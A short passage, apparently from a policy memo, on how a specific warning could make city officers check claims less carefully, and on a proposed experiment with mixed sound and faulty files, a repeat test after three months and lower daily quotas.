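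A specific warning can also lead officers to check less. If they learn that most of these claims are sound, they might clear them all without opening the letters, which would let the six faulty ones through. The city could test this by giving officers a mixture of sound and faulty files, putting the warning on half of the files it applies to, and recording what officers decide and whether they open the letters. It should repeat the test after three months of normal use, when the warning is no longer new. Officers will also need time to read the letters, so the city should reduce the number of files it expects them to close each day.
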